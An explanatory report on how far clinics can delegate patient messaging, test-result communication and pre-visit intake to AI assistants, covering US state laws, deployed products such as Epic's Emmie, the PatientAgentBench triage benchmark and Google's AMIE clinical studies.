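# How far clinics can delegate patient communication to AI: intake, follow-up questions, and laboratory and pregnancy results

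## How messages and test results travel between clinic and patient

Much of medical care takes place between visits. Patients book appointments, describe symptoms, ask about medicines and wait for test results. Clinics reply by telephone, letter, text message or patient portal, the secure website or app where patients read their records and write to their care team. Receptionists, nurses and doctors used to do all of this, but hospitals now pass some of it to AI systems. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that has learned from text to write replies in ordinary language. Some systems draft messages for a clinician to send, and others answer patients directly.

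A routine blood test calls for nearly every kind of message that a clinic might delegate, so it makes a useful first case.

### The path of one blood test

A blood test begins in the consulting room, where a doctor orders it and tells the patient why. In *Routine failures in the process for blood testing*, Litchfield, Bentham and colleagues (2015) used focus groups with patients and staff at four English general practices to reconstruct the steps that follow. The patient goes to reception to book a blood draw with a nurse or phlebotomist (a worker who takes blood), often for a date up to two weeks away. Some patients never come, and one phlebotomist described frightened people who miss appointment after appointment and then stop booking.

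After the blood draw, a hospital laboratory analyses the sample and sends the result to the practice electronically. Nobody normally speaks to the patient at this stage, and a result can go missing without anyone noticing. None of the four practices had a way to detect that a result had failed to come back, or had come back but never reached the patient. Staff often learned that a result was missing only because the patient rang to ask for it.

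In the United States, federal law makes health organisations release test results to the patient portal immediately, so patients can see them before any clinician has, according to KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You*. The result also goes to the clinician who ordered the test. The American Medical Association's *Must all test results be reviewed by patients' primary care physician?* (2025) states that this clinician, not the patient's regular doctor, is responsible for managing it. Responsibility becomes less clear when the result arrives after the patient has left the emergency department, or after the trainee who ordered the test has moved to another clinic. The regular doctor may not know why the test was ordered. In interviews for *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* (Wright, Lennox and colleagues, 2020), hospital practitioners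 described no consistent view of who must follow up a result or when that duty ends.

In Britain, receptionists have often had to explain test results to patients. *Protocol for using mixed methods and process improvement methodologies*, a plan for research on receptionists' work, cites a UK survey in which 98% of practices expected patients to ring reception for normal results. In 18% of practices, receptionists also had to call patients whose results were abnormal. They are not required to have training for either task. At the practices in the Litchfield study, receptionists worked from a script that the doctor had written beside the result, and they could not answer questions beyond it. Some doctors wrote helpful comments, while others left the default text.

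The last step is acting on the result, and each side may be waiting for the other to do it. For *'I guess I'll wait to hear'*, Watson, Salisbury and colleagues (2022) interviewed 28 patients and the 19 doctors who had ordered their blood tests. One man's C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, was 114, far above the normal range. The comment on file was that he should see a doctor if he still had symptoms. His doctor thought he would probably have contacted the man himself about such a figure, but was sure the patient would call if he got worse. The patient told the interviewer, "I've never, ever asked for my test results."

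It is hard to say how often test results go astray. Watson and colleagues cite a review of US studies in which clinics failed to follow up between 6.8% and 62% of laboratory tests, a range too wide to serve as an estimate. They also cite an analysis of 50 British negligence claims about test results. In just under half, nobody had told the patient of an abnormal result, and in 36% a doctor had not acted on one. Litchfield and colleagues counted six points at which the process could fail. Doctors could see only one of them, when a result never arrives from the laboratory. The other five depended on the patient doing the right thing at the right time. Both British studies are small, and both describe practices that relied mainly on the telephone. A portal spares patients the wait on a busy phone line, but does not by itself ensure that anyone acts on a result.

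### Three acts in "giving a result"

Judith Miller, a 76-year-old in Milwaukee whose case KFF Health News followed, had routine blood work in July 2025, and the results appeared on her patient portal the same day. Her doctor wrote the next day that her tests were fine overall. Miller wrote back to ask about two values outside the normal range, a high carbon dioxide level and a low anion gap (a figure calculated from the salts in the blood). While she waited, she put the results into Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which reported nothing alarming. Four weeks and a couple of messages later, the doctor ordered a repeat test and an additional one that Miller had suggested, and both came back normal.

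Giving Miller her test results involved three separate steps. First, the portal conveyed the values in July. Second, her doctor explained in outline what they meant for her, and Claude attempted a detailed explanation. Third, a clinician had to decide what to do next, which took a month. The second and third steps are clinical judgement, which means deciding what a finding means for a particular patient or what should be done about it. Only a clinician could take the third step.

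A person can also pass on a judgement without making one, as receptionists routinely do, but it is hard to do accurately. In the Watson study, one doctor left a comment that a man's results were improving and that he should repeat the test in two weeks. The patient, who heard the results only because he went in to ask, said the receptionist told him that it was all clear, then added that they wanted another blood test "on one particular thing".

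When a patient asks what a slightly high value means, a receptionist has no script for the answer and must get someone else. A language model can go on to explain the value and then give advice in the same fluent tone, and the patient may not notice that it has moved from reporting a result to interpreting it and advising on it. Whoever sets up such a system therefore has to decide where it should stop.

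### The systems in use

The oldest automated systems follow a script. A phone menu plays recordings and routes the call according to the keys the caller presses. In its basic form, it has no access to the patient's record and cannot handle a question that its designers left out. Text messages from British practices have worked in much the same way. Watson and colleagues found that practices generally set up texting so that patients could not reply. One young woman kept receiving texts inviting her to get in touch if a treatment had not worked, but the only way she knew to do so was to book an appointment or a phone call.

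Chat and voice systems built on language models take questions in the patient's own words, and many can read the patient's record. The most prominent in 2026 is Emmie, from Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records. HIT Consultant reported that Sutter Health in California was the first to go live with Emmie's conversational version, Ask Emmie. Reid Health (2026), which serves Indiana and Ohio, followed in May. Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026) announced another adopter at the end of August.

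Each hospital enables different functions in Emmie, so a buyer can infer little from the name about what the system may do. According to Sutter Health's *Emmie*, a patient FAQ, the main assistant can find and summarise whatever the patient can already see in the portal, including results and visit notes, and can answer general health questions. It cannot book appointments, write to the care team or change the record. Reid Health's *MyReid Patient Portal* describes an Emmie that books and moves appointments by text message and offers a symptom checker, which asks the patient questions and then recommends home care, an appointment, urgent care or the emergency department. Such a symptom checker carries far more risk than a search of old visit notes.

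Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut uses a rival, PatientGPT, from K Health. The Miami Herald's *Hospitals Are Deploying AI Chatbots. Doctors Are Divided* reports that PatientGPT reads the patient's record, books online visits at any hour and assembles the patient's questions and history for the doctor. Atlantic Health in New Jersey has begun to release a version that brings in a clinician when needed, according to EMARKETER's *Atlantic Health brings PatientGPT into MyChart portal for personalized health guidance*. Oracle (2026), another records vendor, made its own AI portal generally available in the US in August. The portal explains diagnoses and test results in plain language.

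Clinicians use drafting tools on their side of the record, and patients never interact with them. When a clinician at Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston, opens a laboratory or imaging result in the inbox, Epic's tool for clinicians, Art, drafts a comment to the patient. The clinician then edits and sends it. WashU has extended Art's draft replies to all its outpatient clinicians, who receive thousands of drafts a month.

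Patients also consult chatbots that no clinic has chosen. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* lists three health products that technology companies launched in early 2026: OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and Microsoft's Copilot Health. OpenAI reports that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask a health question each week. A consumer chatbot works from whatever the patient supplies, whether a full set of results or one screenshot, and it cannot order a test or alert the doctor. TechTarget also cites early data in which 42% of people who used an AI chatbot did not follow up with a doctor, so a clinic may never learn what the patient read.

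### Degrees of delegation

How much a clinic has delegated depends less on the type of software than on whether a person sees the message, and when.

| Degree | When a person looks | If the message is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, clinician sends | Before the patient reads it (review before sending) | The clinician can correct or discard it |
| AI speaks, clinician watches | During the conversation (live monitoring) | The clinician can interrupt, perhaps after the patient has read the error |
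| AI speaks, staff check a sample | Later (audit afterwards) | Staff can correct it if it falls in the sample |
| AI speaks, nobody checks | Never | The patient has to notice |

Clinics can add escalation to any of these, which means passing the conversation to a named person who can act on it. Epic says Emmie can move a patient with a billing question to a live chat with staff.

Memorial Hermann's result comments belong in the first row. Emmie at Sutter is closer to the last, because the patient's provider does not see the chats and the logs stay out of the legal medical record. Sutter Health reviews the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that patients leave, and an Epic director told Newsweek, in an article republished by the Miami Herald, that the company runs thousands of automated tests and validates Emmie's output daily. These checks can show that the system as a whole is getting worse,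 but they will not alert a doctor when the assistant's wording leads a patient to misread a kidney result.

The same director, Trevor Berceau, told TechTarget that Epic is weighing openness against trust. The article cites survey data in which a quarter of patients would rather describe embarrassing symptoms to a chatbot, and a patient who knows the doctor will read the transcript may leave them out. But because Epic keeps the chats closed, the doctor starts the next visit without knowing what the hospital's own software has already told the patient.

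### Why clinics want to delegate

Message volume has grown quickly without replacing other work. Researchers at NYU Langone Health analysed more than 8 billion contacts between patients and providers in Epic's records from 2020 to 2025. Messages written by patients rose from 0.99 to 2.50 per patient a year (HealthExec, *Portal messaging proves ‘an expansion of between-visit care’*), while telephone calls fell by only 6% and office visits rose by 17%. Messages are unevenly spread across patients. AJMC (2026) notes that 30% of active patients sent a message in the first quarter of 2025, and that those who write now send 5.4 a year, up from 2.2.

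In Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic*, Tim Burdick, a family physician at Dartmouth Health, says he gets roughly 500 messages a week and that the load keeps physicians like him working until 9:30 p.m. His volume is high but not extreme. The University of Michigan's *Study finds family medicine physicians receive highest number of electronic in-basket messages* reports that 295 primary care doctors averaged about 15 inbox items per clinic hour in 2023, including test results, refill requests and forms to sign. British family doctors spend an estimated 1.5 to 2 hours a day on test results alone, according to Watson and colleagues.

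Hospitals give other reasons for using chatbots. American patients wait a month on average to see a doctor, according to a 2025 survey cited by the Miami Herald, and a chatbot answers at night. Hospitals would also rather patients use the hospital's assistant than a general-purpose one.

Charging for messages is one alternative to delegating them to AI, and its effect has been modest. After the Mayo Clinic began billing for some messages in August 2023, message threads fell 8.8% in six months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient message billing cut provider workload, but not ED visits*.

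Drafting tools have so far saved little time per message. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds and notes that reviewing the drafts may cancel it out. Physicians who work with Burdick estimate that they save about 25% on shorter messages, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), but nobody timed it. Memorial Hermann (2026) reports a saving of nine seconds per result comment. If that average holds across the 55,000 messages Art has helped to write there, the health system has saved about 140 hours in total.

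At Memorial Hermann, patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about their results when the clinician had started from a draft. A fuller explanation could well reduce follow-up messages. But clinicians chose when to use the draft, and they may have used it more for simple results that would have raised few questions anyway.

AI appears to save more staff time when no clinician reads the message first. HIT Consultant, in a trade report on Epic's products, says that billing messages to staff at Rush University Medical Center fell by 58% once Emmie was answering patients. Clinics that want to reduce after-hours work will therefore be tempted by the options in the lower rows of the table. Those options pose little risk to anyone's health when the question is about a bill, but they may not be safe for a question about an abnormal blood count.

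## Sorting exchanges by how much clinical judgement they need

A patient can ask about a bill and an abnormal blood count in the same chat, minutes apart, so a clinic has to decide what to delegate by type of exchange rather than by channel. Three categories are enough for most purposes. Administrative exchanges deal with logistics, such as booking, billing or whether a result is ready, and contain no information about the patient's health. Informational exchanges give the patient health information that is general, or that a clinician has already approved, and require no new decision about the patient. The third category is exchanges that need clinical judgement, which covers everything else.

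### Four questions

1. Does the exchange concern this patient's health? Pure logistics is administrative, and a general question about health is informational. If the patient's own health comes into it, go on to the next question.
2. Does the right answer depend on facts outside the message that somebody has to weigh? If so, the exchange needs clinical judgement. If not, it is informational.
3. What happens to the patient if the answer is wrong?
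4. Would anyone notice the error in time to correct it?

Weighing a fact takes more clinical judgement than looking it up. To answer "What was my haemoglobin in March?", the system only has to copy a value from the record. "Is my haemoglobin all right?" is harder because the answer may depend on last year's value, a pregnancy or a new medicine. Even a short question that looks simple can need judgement. The safe answer to "Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" depends on whether the patient has kidney disease or takes a blood thinner, and the patient may mention neither.

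When the category is in doubt, the questions about harm and detection decide it. If a wrong answer could hurt someone and nobody would notice in time, the exchange belongs one category higher than it first seemed. Reception staff will notice a wrong appointment time when the patient arrives, and a patient who gets a false alarm about a result will call the clinic. But a patient wrongly told that all is well has no reason to call, so false reassurance is the error a clinic is least likely to discover.

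A message takes the category of its most demanding part, and every new message in a conversation needs sorting again.

### Where the law draws the line

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in September 2024, regulates the use of generative AI to communicate "patient clinical information" to patients. It defines this as information relating to a patient's health status, excluding scheduling, billing and other clerical matters. A clinic that uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information must tell them that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a person. The clinic must put this notice at the top of a letter or email, display it throughout a chat, and say it at the start and end of a phone call. It may omit the notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

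AB 3030 requires a notice and forbids nothing. An unreviewed AI message explaining a biopsy would satisfy it, provided that the notice was there.

AB 1979 contains a ban. The legislature passed the bill in August 2026. Newsom signed it and vetoed two other health AI bills, AB 2575 and SB 903, according to Holland & Knight's law firm alert *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). He signed AB 1979 on September 30, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

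The final text, which appears on a bill-tracking site as GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), prohibits a clinic from using AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves to licensed professionals. It also prohibits using AI to direct or instruct unlicensed staff in performing such a function, so a clinic can't have software work out what a result means and a receptionist read the answer aloud. When AI output informs a patient's care, the clinic must also take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider can still exercise independent judgement.

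The bill was stricter in March, when it would have barred AI from any activity requiring a licensed professional's judgement, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). The drafts collected in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that a later version required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI system's output. That wording was also dropped, leaving the duty to take "reasonable steps".

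How much the ban adds is debatable. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) points out that only a licensed human being may practise medicine in California already, and that an AI system may not diagnose or treat. AB 1979 extends this principle to the other licensed professions and puts the duty on the clinic that deploys the software. It does not list the reserved functions, so a clinic has to find them in the law governing each profession, which is unlikely to mention chatbots.

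AB 1979 does not apply to automated decision systems used for communication that involves no professional judgement. Its examples are telling patients that their record has changed, sending reminders and helping patients find information they ask for. The law defines an automated decision system as one that issues "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. A language model that writes three paragraphs about a patient's kidneys doesn't obviously fit that definition. This hardly matters for reminders, which need no licence anyway, but a clinic would be unwise to rely on the exemption for a chatbot's free-form explanations.

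In Utah, licensed professionals must prominently tell people when generative AI is handling a "high-risk" interaction as part of their service. The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines two main kinds of high-risk interaction: those that collect sensitive information, including health data, and those that provide personalised advice or information, including medical advice, that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision.

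Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether an interaction must meet both conditions to be high-risk. The law firm Knobbe's *AI Compliance Chart for Businesses* (2025) joins them with "or", while the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah’s 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) joins them with "and". A symptom questionnaire that gives no advice is high-risk only under the "or" reading. The statute lists the conditions with "or" before the last item, which favours Knobbe's reading. A clinic can easily avoid the dispute, because Utah will not take action over disclosure if the AI clearly identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout. Lawmakers have extended the scheme only to July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*.

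### "Your result is normal"

When a message tells a patient that a blood test result is normal, its legal position depends partly on who decided that, which the patient can't tell from the text. The AI may have repeated the doctor's note, "normal, no action". It may have reworded the laboratory's mark showing that the value was within its reference range. Or it may have compared several values with the patient's history and concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

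Under AB 3030, each version needs the notice unless a provider has read the message, because each relates to the patient's health status.

Under AB 1979, it matters a great deal whether software repeats a doctor's comment, which takes no professional judgement, or reaches its own conclusion from the patient's history, which is very close to diagnosis. Relaying the laboratory's mark is harder to classify. A reference range describes where most healthy people's values fall, and a value inside it can still be bad news for a patient whose last reading was twice as high. Someone who hears "normal" will probably take it to mean "you are fine", which the laboratory never claimed. The law is not in force until January, so no licensing board has yet had to rule on the point.

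In Utah, the form of the message also matters. The statute covers systems that simulate conversation, so it may not cover a one-way text, while the same words in a chat are personalised information that a patient could rely on when deciding not to see a doctor. The law may also not apply if a person approves each message before it is sent, because Utah defines generative AI as working with "limited or no human oversight". The law firm Knobbe considers a financial consultant who must approve each of a chatbot's recommendations before the client sees it, and concludes that disclosure may not be required. A nurse who approves result messages one by one is in much the same position.

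| | AI alone: "Your result is ready" | AI alone: "Your result is normal" | "Your result is normal", after a licensed provider has read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 (California) | No notice, if readiness counts as clerical | Notice and a route to a person | No notice |
| AB 1979 (California) | Allowed, as an update to the record | Allowed if the AI repeats a clinician's decision; doubtful if it relies on the laboratory's range; probably banned if it decides for itself | Allowed, if the provider was free to disagree |
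| Utah | Disclosure if the patient asks | Disclosure probably required in a chat | Disclosure may not be required |

All three laws are stricter about messages that explain what a result means than about notices that a result is ready. Only AB 1979 could stop a clinic from sending an explanation.

### What written protocols teach

Clinics faced this problem long before they had software. A doctor with two hundred results to report can't ring every patient, so she writes a protocol and a nurse or medical assistant makes the calls. Under a protocol for thyroid tests, the caller might give the patient a set sentence and the date of the next test if the value is in range and the dose has not changed. If the patient mentions palpitations, or asks something the protocol doesn't cover, the caller passes the call to the doctor. English receptionists in the Litchfield study read from scripts, which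 were a rougher version of the same arrangement.

Delegation works here because the doctor has already made the judgement for a group of patients she has defined. The assistant only has to recognise whether this patient belongs to the group. Software can take over that task, and in some respects should do it better. It can check the same conditions every time, and if it sends the doctor's own words, it won't garble them as the receptionist in the Watson study apparently did.

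Other parts of the arrangement don't carry over to software. A nurse on the telephone may hear that the patient is breathless, or realise that she is talking to the patient's daughter. She has the training to depart from the protocol when it plainly doesn't fit, and a board can take away her licence if she does so badly. A medical assistant has less training but can at least sense that a call is going wrong and fetch someone. Software has only the conditions somebody wrote into it and what the patient chooses to type. A wrong condition in a program also affects every patient it applies to until someone finds the fault, whereas a nurse who misreads a protocol misinforms only the patients on her list.

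The closest software equivalent of a protocol is therefore a fixed text that a rule selects. If a language model rewrites the text for each patient, the doctor has not approved the new wording. If the model also answers questions afterwards, the protocol no longer covers the conversation. Fixed text is also legally simpler, because Utah's definition covers only "non-scripted outputs" and AB 3030 applies to messages that generative AI has produced.

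### When a routine request hides a symptom

Many clinics sort messages by the label the patient chooses. If the patient presses 2 for prescriptions or picks "refill" from a list, the system treats whatever follows as a refill request. A patient might then write, "Please refill my methotrexate. I've had a fever since Sunday." Methotrexate suppresses the immune system, and a fever in someone who takes it can mean a dangerous infection. The fever means the message needs clinical judgement, but the system still handles it as an administrative request.

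Patients can't be expected to know which of their sentences matters, so the system has to identify it. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in July 2026 by a team at Amazon Health AI, tested whether AI agents do this. The team generated 1,200 fictional patients, each with a medical record, a reason for getting in touch and a personality, and had a language model play them. The agent being tested could use 15 tools to book visits, request refills, start telehealth calls and update the patient's details. It could see the record but had to learn the reason for contact through conversation, in up to 15 turns.

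Two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, graded every conversation against 102 criteria written with clinicians. The criteria fall under six headings, and a conversation needs an average of 3 out of 5 to pass a heading. Triage, the heading that matters most here, covers whether the agent asked enough questions before acting and recommended the right level of care. The graders scored triage even when a conversation looked purely administrative. The table shows the share of conversations that each of the ten tested models passed.

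| Model | Task completion | Clinical safety | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 98% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 91% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 80% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 94% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99% | 79% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 56% | 32% |

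Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the patient's request in almost every conversation but failed triage in nearly two thirds of them. A clinic that judges its chatbot only by the share of requests completed would miss these failures.

Even the weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. The hardest cases were routine requests from patients with complicated histories. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe a patient who wants to change pharmacy and whose record shows several medicines, suicidal thoughts and worsening symptoms. Agents often treated such requests as purely administrative and asked no clinical questions. The four strongest models also scored 0.25 to 0.33 points lower overall on changes to a patient's details than on health concerns. But only 4% of the scenarios involved such changes, and part of the gap may come from the scoring, which defaults to 4 when the agent has little to do.

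The patient's manner had a large effect on triage, which was worst with sceptical, stoic and terse patients, who volunteer little. GPT-5.5's average score differed by 0.79 points between the personalities it handled best and worst. If a patient plays down symptoms, their refill request will look routine.

The test may make the models look worse than they would in an ordinary clinic. Two thirds of the scenarios are complicated by design. The AI graders were also harsher than the clinicians who checked a sample of 75 conversations, scoring triage about half a point lower. The clinicians' own triage scores were within a point of one another only 70% of the time, so the standard itself is uncertain. On the other hand, the two graders rank first and second overall in the test, and the top four models all come from their two families. The paper acknowledges the risk that graders favour their own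 style. No receptionists took the same test, so it can't show whether software misses more than the people it would replace.

Much of the weakness seems fixable without a better model. When the team added instructions on clinical screening and safety to the agent, Opus 4.8's average triage score rose from 3.70 to 4.36 and Sonnet 5's from 3.77 to 4.30. The instructions came from the benchmark's findings, and the team measured the improvement on the same benchmark, so the gain with real patients will probably be smaller. A clinic could still copy the idea at almost no cost by having the system ask, before every refill, whether the patient's health has changed.

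### Eight messages

| Message | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patient: "Can I move Thursday's appointment to next week?" | Administrative | It concerns only the calendar |
| Patient: "Is my blood test back yet?" | Administrative | The answer is yes or no and carries no finding |
| Patient: "What does a cholesterol test measure?" | Informational | The answer is the same for everyone |
| Patient: "What did the doctor write about my result?" (The comment on file is "normal, no action") | Informational | A clinician has already decided, and the system repeats the comment |
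| Patient: "Please refill my blood pressure tablets." (The prescription has two refills left) | Disputed | See below |
| Clinic: "Your result is normal." (AI relies on the laboratory's range) | Disputed | See below |
| Patient: "Please refill my methotrexate. I've had a fever since Sunday." | Clinical judgement | The fever may change whether the patient should take the next dose |
| Patient: "My potassium is a bit high. Should I stop my tablets?" | Clinical judgement | The answer depends on the tablets, the kidneys and the earlier results |

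Any of these exchanges can change category. If the patient with the Thursday appointment adds that she feels too dizzy to drive, her message needs clinical judgement.

People can reasonably disagree about whether a plain refill needs clinical judgement. One view is that it is administrative, because the prescriber has already decided that the patient could have two more supplies without another consultation, and a system that issues one is carrying out that decision. The opposing view is that the prescriber decided on the facts of that day, and the patient may since have started another medicine or begun to faint. Vatanparvar and colleagues take this second view, arguing that a refill without screening can miss a new drug interaction. The questions about harm and detection suggest that the answer depends on the drug. A clinic might release a skin cream automatically but first ask a question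 or two of anyone who takes a blood thinner.

The disagreement over the "normal" message is harder to resolve. One side sees it as a laboratory flag put into plain English, which the patient could have read on the portal anyway, while the other sees it as reassurance that no clinician has given. False reassurance could do serious harm and would probably go unnoticed, so under the four questions the message needs clinical judgement. It can stay informational if it is reworded as "this value is within the laboratory's usual range; your doctor has not yet commented", which adds no interpretation to the laboratory's result.

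### A strict line or a permissive one

The strict position is that AI should do nothing that calls for a licensed professional's judgement, however small the task. National Nurses United, the union whose California affiliate sponsored AB 1979, argues that AI doing or guiding licensed work blurs the line between assisting clinicians and replacing them, and expects employers to exploit this to save on labour. The concern has merit because the steps from reporting a value to explaining it to advising on it are small, and a clinic under pressure can take them one at a time without ever deciding to let software practise medicine. A strict rule is also easier for staff to apply than a case-by-case estimate of risk.

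In a statement quoted by the Medical Board of California, Mia Bonta, the assembly member who wrote AB 1979, cites a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a deliberately biased model. If people don't reliably catch bad AI judgements, there is a case for keeping clinical judgement out of the software. The finding also raises a problem for AB 3030, which stops requiring its notice once a provider has reviewed the message.

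The Medical Board of California lists Epic and Adventist Health as opponents of the July version of AB 1979, and Kaiser Permanente and the California Hospital Association as opposed unless the legislature amended it. The Board, which was neutral, doesn't give their reasons, but one argument for the permissive position is that American patients can see their results at once. A clinic that forbids its assistant to explain them therefore leaves the patient to wait, as Judith Miller did, or to ask a consumer chatbot. The bill also favours consumer chatbots, because its ban on performing licensed functions binds hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices, while it imposes only confidentiality duties on a company that offers a health chatbot directly to consumers.

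The strict side has the stronger argument about false reassurance, since even the better models in the benchmark failed triage in 12% to 24% of conversations. The permissive side is right that delay also harms people, and that doctors could make in advance many of the judgements that seem necessary when a message is sent. A clinic that wants its software to tell patients that a result is normal can ask its doctors to write down, for each test, what counts as normal and for which patients. This will be easy for some tests. Where the doctors can't agree on the wording, a clinician should send the message.

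## Taking the patient's history before a visit

Many patients will have their first long exchange with a clinic's AI during intake, when the system asks what is wrong before an appointment. A system that chooses its own questions exercises some clinical judgement, even though intake, which collects information for a doctor and need not tell the patient anything, looks safer to delegate than a message about a result. Some systems being tested also tell patients what they might have.

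### What intake consists of

Intake starts with the main complaint, the problem that made the patient book a visit. The questioner asks how it began and how it has changed, then asks about past illnesses, family history, living circumstances, medicines and allergies. Throughout, the questioner has to check for red flags, which are symptoms or statements that may signal an emergency, such as chest pain or heavy bleeding.

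The answers go into a summary for the clinician, often a SOAP note. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (what the clinician thinks is wrong) and plan (what should happen next). The assessment and plan are clinical judgements, so software that drafts a complete SOAP note does much more than take a history.

There is a good case for letting software ask the questions. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* cites studies in which doctors' notes persistently differed from what patients had told them, partly because the doctors lacked time. It also cites evidence that computerised questioning produces better and more consistent histories than doctors' records alone.

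Choosing follow-up questions takes more judgement than working through a fixed questionnaire that a doctor has approved. For example, if a man books a visit for indigestion and the system asks only about meals, it will miss that his pain comes on when he climbs stairs, which could point to a heart problem. The doctor then receives a summary that describes indigestion, with no sign that a question is missing.

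The riskiest judgement in intake is deciding that a symptom can wait. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health on cases written by clinicians. It underestimated the urgency of 52% of them, according to Digital Health Insights, often advising people to watch and wait. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but did worse where the danger was less obvious. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* also reports serious concerns about ChatGPT Health's safeguards for people in a suicidal crisis. ChatGPT Health is a consumer product, and the test didn't involve real patients. But an intake system faces the same decision whenever a patient mentions something worrying, because moving on to the next question treats the symptom as one that can wait.

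### The AMIE study in Boston

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that Google built on its Gemini models. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it between April and November 2025 at a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center practice that serves about 40,000 patients. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in The Lancet in October, when Google announced it in Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026).

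Patients who had booked an urgent appointment for a single problem exchanged typed messages with AMIE on a computer up to five days before the visit. AMIE kept a running summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and used these to choose each question. It then summarized the patient's answers and invited corrections before presenting possible diagnoses as things to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

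A qualified internist watched every chat over a shared screen. The internist had to interrupt if anyone seemed at immediate risk, if the chat with AMIE distressed the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the internist spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

Of the 114 patients who began, 100 finished the chat and 98 also attended their appointment. System failures ended the chat for five, and another seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol. The remaining two had concerns that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. In both cases, the reason on the booking did not match what the patient wanted to discuss. A clinic that uses the booking to decide who may talk to its chatbot may also admit patients it means to exclude.

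No supervisor had to stop a chat, though 98 conversations are too few to rule out uncommon serious errors. The preprint describes three occasions when a supervisor spoke up, once to ask about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. Reports on the Lancet version give higher numbers. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* counts one hallucination (a false statement the AI made up) and five cases that needed clinical clarification. Digital Trends describes those five as additions of missing clinical information. In a clinic without live monitoring, nobody would have made the two remarks about emergencies that the preprint describes.

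The study can't show how AMIE handles a real emergency, because clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care.

Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of those, they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In the other 44, they found the material helpful in 33 and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. One doctor rated it somewhat harmful. In interviews, doctors compared the transcripts to the work of a third-year medical student and said they could spend the visit checking a history instead of collecting one. The material's effect on the 38 visits without a survey is unknown, and doctors who liked it may have been more likely to respond.

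AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). The final diagnosis was among the top three in about 75% of cases and first in 56%. Reviewers determined the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later. No test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 patients, so AMIE's list was compared with a clinician's opinion, and that clinician may have read the list first. This could have raised AMIE's score, although accuracy was only somewhat lower among the 46 patients with a confirming test.

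Physicians who did not know the source of each plan gave AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses similar ratings, but judged the doctors' management plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read both the record and AMIE's transcript.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE shortened visits or improved diagnoses compared with a paper questionnaire or no intake at all. It also used a second doctor for every patient, so it offers no evidence that AMIE saves labour. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, and many of its authors work for Google.

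### Taking a history without giving advice

The year before, a largely overlapping Google team had tested a stricter design. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of AMIE with guardrails. It may give patients general information but not "individualized medical advice", defined as a diagnosis for the particular patient or a recommendation fitted to them, such as a medicine, test, referral or change in lifestyle.

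A consultation runs as follows:

1. An AI agent takes the history, forms a list of possible diagnoses that it keeps to itself, and asks more questions to narrow it down.
2. Another agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual advice, the agent rewrites it, up to three times.
3. The system summarises what it has heard, asks the patient to confirm it and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.
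4. Further software drafts a SOAP note and a message giving the patient a diagnosis and next steps.
5. A doctor reads the transcript and drafts later and edits them. The doctor then approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and said that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

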